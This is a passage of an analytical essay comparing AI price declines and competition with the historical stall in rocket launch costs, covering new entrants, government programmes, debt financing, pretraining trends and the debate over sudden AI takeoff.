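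*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most cautious estimates of how fast AI prices have fallen. It covers the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers and uses benchmark scores to estimate how capable many of them were. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give central estimates between 29% and 59%, and some of their intervals include no fall.

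| What the figure follows | Approximate fall per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score, since 2023 | 92% (13-fold) |
| Price of a given benchmark level, second study | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Cheapest token from a model in the top quarter for January 2025, or better | 57% |
| Price per token at constant capability, all models | 40% |
| Price per token of the same model over time | 7% |
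| Launch, average cost per kilogram, 1960–2025 | 5% |

Part of the gap between 92% and 40% comes from following the cheapest good model instead of the whole market, and part probably comes from counting whole answers instead of tokens, since models differ in how many tokens they need. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, so this does not contradict the 13-fold figure. The 13-fold figure is best read as the rate for a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can pass the exam, and most customers will have seen a slower fall.

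These figures are prices, and investors may be covering part of the cost. The companies' losses could exaggerate the trend, but they could not produce most of it. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary, thought the curve would be much flatter with those losses added. The same doubt applies to the prices of Europe's subsidised rockets. But a company that starts selling at half its cost halves the price only once. For subsidy alone to cut the price 13-fold two years in a row, a company that began by charging the full cost would have to end up charging a 169th of it.

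### Buyers, contracts and rivals in 2026

AI companies have far more customers than launch companies had during the last part of the stall, when American agencies bought about 12 launches a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that by May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, had annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is also growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the cumulative total doubles about every nine months.

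Most AI customers also have reason to care about price, because a mistake usually costs them little. The rule for choosing between a proven rocket and a cheaper newcomer applies here too. Suppose an established model costs 30 cents per task and a new one costs 3 cents but fails two percentage points more often. The new model is the better deal as long as a failure costs less than $13.50. A satellite owner risking $500 million would usually do better with the proven rocket.

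Some AI work does resemble a satellite launch. If a failure costs $10,000, the same two percentage points are worth $200 per task, and the price of the model hardly matters. A reader who signs as Mira commented under Roodman and Bye's summary that businesses also pay for retries, for checking and for the person who approves the result. Those costs probably fall much more slowly. As AI takes on more valuable work, its customers could become less sensitive to price, though they are still far from the US Air Force's position.

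Cost-plus contracts are rare in the AI market. Developers post a price and pay for their own overruns, so a company that finds a cheaper way to answer a question keeps the difference until its rivals catch up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so cutting that by a tenth would save about $1 billion a quarter. The companies also don't exist to provide jobs. Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company on the Forbes Global 2000 list.

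The clearest difference between AI and launch is competition among suppliers. In Zhu's data, 14 models were at or above the middle of the market for capability in January 2025, and 268 had reached that same level by July 2026. Epoch AI has found that the best open models, which anyone can download, lag the leading models by a year or less even when they run on a single consumer graphics card. SpaceX claims a lead of at least ten years in landing boosters. That difference probably explains why AI companies have had to pass on their savings while SpaceX could keep them.

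Zhu's data do contain a warning, because the index of prices at constant capability rose by about 5% between January and July 2026, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. If it had kept falling at 40% a year, it would have dropped by about 26%. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so the market price falls mainly when a better model arrives at a similar price, and a flat stretch may only mean that none did. Two months in 2025 account for half of the whole decline. Adding August 2026 restores a steep fall, though Zhu collected the August prices differently.

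The shortage of AI chips is another possible explanation. Epoch AI reports that demand still exceeds supply, and a company with no spare chips gains little by cutting prices to attract customers. It still gains from making its models more efficient, because it can then serve more customers with the same chips. Costs would then keep falling while prices stayed high, as happened with Falcon 9 after 2017.

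On balance, AI in 2026 differs from launch during the stall because it has many buyers, high volume and fixed prices. The evidence for strong price competition is good for 2025 but more mixed for the first half of 2026.

### A government AI project

Governments could recreate some of the conditions that stalled launch by taking over AI development or becoming its main customer. The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The recommendation calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

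Despite its name, the plan is closer to NASA's use of contractors than to a state laboratory. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest in American defence supply, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before lower-priority ones.

Axios (2025) reported that in February 2025 the commission was still pressing for the idea, while the Trump administration and Congress favoured light regulation. By mid-2026 the debate had widened to include ownership of AI companies. On 5 June President Trump said of them, "You make them a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, interpreted this as openness to partial government ownership, which Senator Bernie Sanders also supports.

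The supporters of government control have different aims. The commission wanted to beat China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want to leave it to a few rich owners. On the other side, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

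Launch costs fell most steeply during the space race, when the government cared more about speed than price, so launch history does not support a simple objection to government projects. Progress stopped after the race was won, when the government needed far fewer launches but kept buying them from the same few companies. By analogy, a crash programme for AI might bring several years of fast progress, then risk a stall if it left behind a few contractors with one main customer and no reason to cut costs.

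The effect would depend largely on the terms, and the commission did not specify whether the government would reimburse companies' costs or pay for results. NASA's cargo programme used fixed prices and helped a newcomer survive, whereas the Pentagon's support for both Boeing and Lockheed Martin kept two expensive rockets flying. A commitment to today's leading AI companies would look more like the Pentagon's arrangement.

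The priority rating could matter more than the money. Chips are already scarce, so private customers would have to wait if the government's orders came first. Private demand is the main advantage AI has over launch, and a large enough government programme could shrink it. A government that owned part of the leading companies would also have a reason to protect them, because it would lose money whenever a newcomer undercut them. European governments have similarly supported Ariane by buying its launches, although their main reason was independence.

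Smaller security purchases are unlikely to have this effect. A government may require domestic AI for its armed forces, as it does with rockets, but such a rule does far less harm when it covers a small part of a large market than when it covers most of it.

### Borrowed money and fewer developers

Competition in AI could also disappear without any government decision, because fixed costs are very high. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year, and about 89% of the yearly total is fixed, compared with about 90% for the Space Shuttle's operations. Running a data centre at half its capacity would nearly double the cost per answer.

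AI developers can cover these costs because demand is high and investors expect it to grow, and they increasingly do so with debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and notes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn.

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all the bonds that companies with good credit ratings will issue. At Epoch AI's price, it would pay for about eight one-gigawatt data centres. The hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects AI companies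 to need even more finance in 2027, and it warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue.

Part of the debt is hard to see. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company builds or buys the data centre, using capital from a group of investors and borrowing the rest privately. The debt then stays off the balance sheet of the hyperscaler that will use the building.

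Something similar happened in the launch industry when the satellite constellations planned in the late 1990s, such as Iridium's, failed. Kistler, which depended on them, ran out of money. Boeing and Lockheed Martin survived with military support and then merged their launch businesses.

A fall in AI investment could end the same way. Weaker developers would close or sell themselves, and governments might support one or two survivors as too important to lose. This seems the most likely way for AI to reach the conditions that stalled launch, because it could happen without anyone choosing it.

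Several differences would soften the effect of a crash in AI. Iridium's backers counted on customers who never came, while AI companies already have many paying customers. Finished data centres would survive a bankruptcy, and whoever bought them cheaply could offer lower prices. Anyone could go on using open models. A crash would therefore set back the development of better models more than it would raise the price of existing abilities.

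Rising costs could reduce the number of leading companies even without a crash. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they will be about 43 times higher in three years, and few companies could pay that. Matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper, so companies would still compete to provide older abilities at low prices. But a company that led by several years could charge what it liked for the newest abilities and would have less reason to improve them.

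### Stalls with other causes

The argument from incentives does not cover technical limits. AI developers could run short of useful training data, electricity, chips or places to build, or each further increase in computing power could bring a smaller gain. Competition gives companies a reason to look for a way round such obstacles but does not guarantee that one exists. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growth in computing power as the key to progress, with new algorithms and data as other crucial factors, so a limit on computing power would matter a great deal. Epoch AI expects training costs and data-centre size to keep growing through 2030.

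Prices could help distinguish a technical stall from one caused by weak competition. If the best models stopped improving but the price of their abilities kept falling quickly, competition would still be working and the obstacle would probably be technical. If prices instead stayed high and a few companies made large profits, the stall would be more like the one in launch. The test is imperfect because a shortage of chips could also keep prices high.

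Incentives that prevent a stall do not make progress safe. Customers reward a developer for better and cheaper models, but a badly controlled model may harm other people. Competition can also make a developer reluctant to delay a release for testing. The Bank of England reported that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, meaning to make them do what people intend and to stop them when they do not. A launch failure destroyed the customer's own satellite, so customers were willing to pay for reliability. AI customers have the same motive only for failures that they notice and that harm them.

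## Whether new organisations restart stalled progress

SpaceX was a new company, and the companies it undercut were selling descendants of 1950s missiles. It is tempting to turn this into a general rule that the firms already selling a stalled technology will not restart it, so a newcomer has to. Gaetani and Whalley report that writers on the space industry often tell its recent history this way. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

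1. Launch costs stalled while established companies ran the industry, and fell after a newcomer arrived.
2. The newcomer did things the established companies could have done but had little reason to do.
3. If AI progress stalls, the leading AI developers will be in the same position.
4. A new organisation is therefore the most likely to restart it.

The history is right for American rockets, but the world average began falling in the 1990s, when customers switched to cheap Soviet designs. Drawing conclusions about AI from rockets is much harder to defend.

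### What SpaceX needed

SpaceX could undercut its rivals because their prices were far above the physical minimum. The first Falcon 9 cost customers about $5,400 per kilogram, compared with an average of $18,500 for systems of the previous decades and perhaps $22 for propellant. The gap left room for a less efficient fuel, a heavier rocket than necessary, and the discount that buyers expect on an unproven rocket. A newcomer cannot offer that discount if the established rocket already sells for close to its minimum cost.

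SpaceX also needed investors who would keep paying after failures. If each launch of Falcon 1, its first rocket, had one chance in three of reaching orbit, a company that could afford only one launch would have a 33% chance of success, while one that could afford four would have an 80% chance of reaching orbit at least once. The real advantage of being able to afford more launches was probably larger, because SpaceX fixed a fault after each failure.

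NASA's $1.6 billion cargo contract gave SpaceX a large customer before Falcon 9 had flown. Gaetani and Whalley suggest that the effects of such early commitments can compound, because each launch makes the next one cheaper and more reliable.

SpaceX could fail in public at low cost. It practised landings using boosters that customers had already paid for, and NASA could replace food and spare parts lost in a failed launch.

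SpaceX began selling its satellite internet service, Starlink, in 2020, ten years after the first cheap Falcon 9 flight. A new company can therefore lower launch prices without needing launches for its own business. SpaceX needed Starlink mainly to make full use of its reusable boosters.

### One success in four attempts

The private companies that tried before SpaceX allow a rough check on these conditions.

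| Company | Money | Large customer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTRAG, 1970s | Private | None | Lost its launch site in Zaire after other governments objected |
| Kistler, from 1993 | Investors, who ran out | Satellite constellations, which collapsed | Bankrupt in 2003 with its rocket unfinished |
| Kistler's successor, 2006–07 | Could not raise its share | NASA | NASA ended the agreement |
| Beal, 1997–2000 | The owner's fortune | None | Closed before building a complete rocket |
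| SpaceX, from 2002 | Musk's fortune, then NASA | NASA | Reached orbit on its fourth attempt |

All of these companies faced the same gap between price and physical cost, so the gap cannot explain which one succeeded. Beal had money but no large customer, and Kistler's successor had NASA as a customer but too little money. Only SpaceX had both a large customer and enough money. None of the others got far enough to find out whether it could survive a failed launch.

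Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX was founded, and could afford to fund it for as long as he liked. It first reached orbit in January 2025. His long-term funding kept the company going, but it still progressed slowly, perhaps because it had no early customer waiting for cargo.

These conditions come from looking at the winner, which is a poor way to find causes. Any feature that SpaceX had and the others lacked will look necessary, even if it was only luck. One of the four attempts succeeded, if Kistler and its successor count as one. If the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 1% to 80%. The count also leaves out companies that closed too early for anyone to remember.

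The four attempts were spread over about thirty years, and the successful one came close to failing. So even if newcomers do end stalls, it may take decades, and how long it takes depends heavily on the number of serious attempts. With a one-in-four chance per attempt and one attempt every eight years, the average wait would be 32 years.

### Why an established company holds back

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the main reason a new organisation may pursue an improvement that an established one neglects. A company that already makes money from a product gains less from a better one than a newcomer would, because the new profit partly replaces the old. Economists call this the replacement effect.

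Suppose that at a price of P million dollars per launch, customers buy (200 − P) / 10 launches a year. Each launch costs the established company $100 million. With no rival, its most profitable price is $150 million, at which it sells five launches a year for a total profit of $250 million. Suppose also that somebody could develop a rocket that costs $20 million per launch.

If the established company builds the rocket, its most profitable price is $110 million per launch. It sells nine launches and makes a profit of $810 million. A newcomer with the same rocket has to charge just under $100 million, or the established company could compete. The newcomer sells ten launches and makes a profit of about $800 million.

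| Who builds the new rocket | Yearly profit without it | Yearly profit with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company, no rival expected | $250 million | $810 million | $560 million |
| Newcomer | 0 | $800 million | $800 million |
| Established company, certain that a rival will otherwise build it | 0 | $810 million | $810 million |

If developing the rocket costs the equivalent of $700 million a year, the newcomer should build it and the comfortable established company should not. The established company should build it, however, if it is sure a rival will do so otherwise, because the old profit will disappear anyway. If it thinks the rival will succeed with probability q, and that building first would keep the rival out, its gain is

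560 + 250 × q

This exceeds 700 only when q, the chance of a successful rival, is above 0.56. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had little reason to put q that high after watching OTRAG, Kistler and Beal fail.

The same logic explains why, in Su and colleagues' model, replacing the old rockets was worth about three times as much to United Launch Alliance with SpaceX in the market as without it. A company that moves late gains less, because if both firms have the cheap rocket and customers care only about price, competition eliminates the profit. United Launch Alliance still built the Vulcan after SpaceX arrived, which makes sense because the Pentagon wants two suppliers and will pay to keep both.

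Gaetani and Whalley cite two other relevant lines of research. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that competition can push established firms to innovate to escape it. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued that when an innovation puts familiar parts together in a new way, an established firm's knowledge of the old arrangement loses its value. That describes the first Falcon 9 quite well, since an unconventional company built it mostly from conventional parts.

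The replacement effect is weak in AI now. A developer that declines to release a better model does not keep its old profits, because customers can move to a rival's model within months. In terms of the example, q is close to 1. If a merger or a crash left one dominant developer, q would fall and the effect would strengthen.

### Google, OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI is the best AI example for the entrant argument. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. OpenAI, founded less than two years earlier, bet that transformers would keep improving as they grew. Its GPT-3 model of 2020 had about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, says the release caught Google entirely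 by surprise.

OpenAI met most of the conditions that SpaceX did. Microsoft gave it long-term funding, starting with $1 billion in 2019. A failed training run wastes computing time, whereas a failed launch can destroy a customer's satellite. According to the essay, the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and huge amounts of text were already in digital form. Nobody had yet combined the chips and the text on that scale, which left OpenAI an opportunity.

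AI was already improving quickly before 2017, largely because of work at Google and other established companies, so OpenAI did not end a stall. It took an idea that Google had published, developed it further and sold it sooner. SpaceX also built on known engineering, but in an industry that had stalled.

Google also responded very differently from the American rocket companies. It put enormous resources into its Gemini models and was competing near the front within a couple of years. According to the essay, Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-2026, and fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding. The essay also lists Google's advantages, including huge profits, data, skilled staff and almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Google's lag of a few months is a much smaller problem than the rocket companies' ten-year lag in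 landing boosters.

xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, is close to a repeat of the SpaceX experiment in another industry, with the same founder and far more money. It built two of the world's largest AI data centres in record time. According to the essay, by mid-2026 it could not make use of the first of them, Colossus 1, and was handing it to Anthropic. xAI was also losing key staff, and the essay rates it as unimportant in the main race for now, though with a possible future in robotics.

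The comparison suggests that SpaceX's competitors mattered as much to its success as its founder did. Musk's competitors in launch had little reason to cut costs, while those in AI were improving as fast as they could.

Anthropic is better evidence that a new company can still reach the front in AI. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and by late 2025 many insiders thought it had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered most. But it did so while the field was progressing, and its founders had helped build OpenAI's models, so its success is weak evidence that only outsiders can restart a stalled field.

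### A slowdown that existing laboratories ended

AI had something like a small stall in 2024, which offers a more direct test. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Later stages teach it to solve problems and follow instructions, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. By the end of 2024, many people thought that pretraining was producing smaller improvements.

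Overall progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. OpenAI, already the market leader, released the first of these in September 2024.

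The other laboratories caught up without a newcomer's help. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared each company's best models on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same speed-up from reinforcement learning.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agrees about the size of Anthropic's acceleration but thinks AI tools probably drove much of it, though METR had no decisive evidence for this. If METR is right, established AI developers have an advantage that rocket companies never had, because their best internal models help them build the next ones.

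Pretraining itself also recovered. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, take the negative logarithm, and average the results:

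L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 OpenAI models. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. METR fitted two straight lines to loss over time, joined where the trend changed. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's chart includes an unreleased internal model that was left out of the fit.

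The typical (geometric mean) probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the correct next token was rising by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year after it. Nine months of growth at the new rate exceeds five years of growth at the old one.

The factor of seven is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

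Loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. METR found no matching bend in 2026 in either Epoch AI's capability index or its own. Three METR researchers have suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling steadily before, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat.

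That flat stretch matters most for the entrant argument. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure, although it came out nearly three years later. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks pretraining never stopped improving and was just less exciting than reinforcement learning. Either way, OpenAI made very slow progress on one important component for years and then fixed the problem itself.

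*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a plausible account of how a sharp bend in AI progress could occur without people or AI systems making discoveries any faster. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all of that research and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim to be sure of this but considers it the leading explanation.

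If gw is right, the bend resembles the fall in launch costs in that known improvements had piled up unused. But here the company that had let them pile up was also the one that used them, and it had good reason to, since Anthropic was overtaking it. Anthropic, which had entered a few years earlier, probably did more to end the flat stretch than any new entrant could have. This supports a weaker version of the entrant argument, that new companies matter because they keep established ones under pressure.

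### Whether a small group can find what a large field has missed

Established AI companies could still all be missing the same idea. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated this online as part of a larger discussion about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly.

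Christiano thought progress happens gradually, because valuable things generally take a lot of work to make and bigger rewards attract more people to that work. In a large industry, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse version of any important invention before the full version appears. He thought the Wright brothers fit this pattern. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes because the first ones were worth so little, and aircraft had a large effect on the world only after decades of investment.

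Yudkowsky thought a small group could find something decisive that the rest of the field had missed. A breakthrough sometimes takes 20 people or 200, and a research team often stops getting much better beyond about 50 core members. Some inventions have no earlier version that does most of the same job. The first atomic bomb, for example, was not a slightly larger version of an ordinary bomb. He also pointed to evolution, where brains grew for hundreds of millions of years with modest results before humans appeared and took over the world.

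In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, Alexander (2022) uses an imaginary company with no sales department to explain Christiano's answer to the example of human evolution. When the company sets one up, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because its chief executive had neglected something obviously profitable for years. Similarly, evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so that ability could jump once evolution happened to favour it. AI companies are trying hard to make their models useful, so they are less likely to overlook such a large improvement.

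Launch fits the story of the missing sales department well, because for decades almost nobody in the industry had a strong reason to cut the cost per kilogram. Engineers knew how to build cheaper rockets, but the improvements went unused until somebody decided to cut costs. SpaceX then beat the whole industry with a small team. That sounds like Yudkowsky's view, but it was possible for the reason Christiano gave for the Wright brothers' success, which is that few people had seriously tried.

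SpaceX also relied on known ideas. Clustered engines and simple designs were decades old, and the DC-X had landed upright in 1993. The launch case therefore gives Yudkowsky little support even on the narrower question of whether small groups find secrets, since SpaceX was a small group doing what others had no reason to do.

This does not refute him. His ally in the debate, Rob Bensinger, argued that the importance people place on an invention has no effect on the physics, so the history of unrelated technologies can't rule out a sudden jump in AI. If an undiscovered method for building much better AI exists, the number of people looking for it affects who finds it and when, but not how large the jump will be. Everyone in a crowded field could also be looking in the same wrong place. According to Alexander, Christiano himself put the chance of a sudden transition at about one in three.

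Alexander describes how Yudkowsky and Christiano repeatedly chose comparisons that favoured their own views, which he calls "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky chose nuclear weapons and Bitcoin, and Christiano chose ships and chess programs. Rockets could easily be used the same way, and the comparison is useful only if the reasons launch costs stalled also apply to AI.

### How often progress jumps

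AI Impacts, a research group then led by Katja Grace, searched the history of 38 technological trends for sudden jumps, measuring each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. Ten events produced jumps of at least a century that were robust to different ways of drawing the trend.

The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so finding ten events in 38 trends does not mean that a quarter of technologies jump. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated the rate for technologies in general at about 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who took part in the 2021 debate, thought the starting estimate for AI should be nearer 5%, because the field had existed for sixty years and nothing in it resembled the new physics behind the atomic bomb.

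Many of the jumps were also in measures that mattered little by themselves. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells several times higher than anything before it but achieved little militarily. Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, was much faster than any ship.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, so the same jump counts for more when earlier progress was slow. The first Falcon 9 cut the cost per kilogram about 3.5-fold from the average of earlier systems, though the Saturn V had been as cheap. That equals about 43 years of progress at Terzi and Nicoli's average decline of 2.9% a year, and over a century at the 1.2% a year that learning alone might have produced during the stall. In AI, a 3.5-fold drop would equal about six months of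 progress at the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI found in the price of reaching a given benchmark score, or about two and a half years at Zhu's more cautious estimate of 40% a year.

An AI company could therefore gain an advantage as large as SpaceX's initial one and lose it almost at once unless it kept improving. SpaceX had years to raise money, recover from explosions and learn to land boosters while its rivals' costs hardly moved. A new AI company today would not have that time.

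AI is a much more crowded field than launch was. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that hundreds of AI startups have each raised at least $100 million, compared with four serious private attempts at orbit in about thirty years. If 200 of those startups each had an independent 1% chance of a major breakthrough, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. Their chances are not really independent, because most use similar methods and the same chips.

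The same essay counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading AI model costs. Few founders could pay for four attempts at one, the way SpaceX's founder could pay for four launches of a small rocket. A startup with a better idea would probably need funding from one of the large companies, and according to the essay, the current leaders are at least as likely to absorb the idea as to lose to it.
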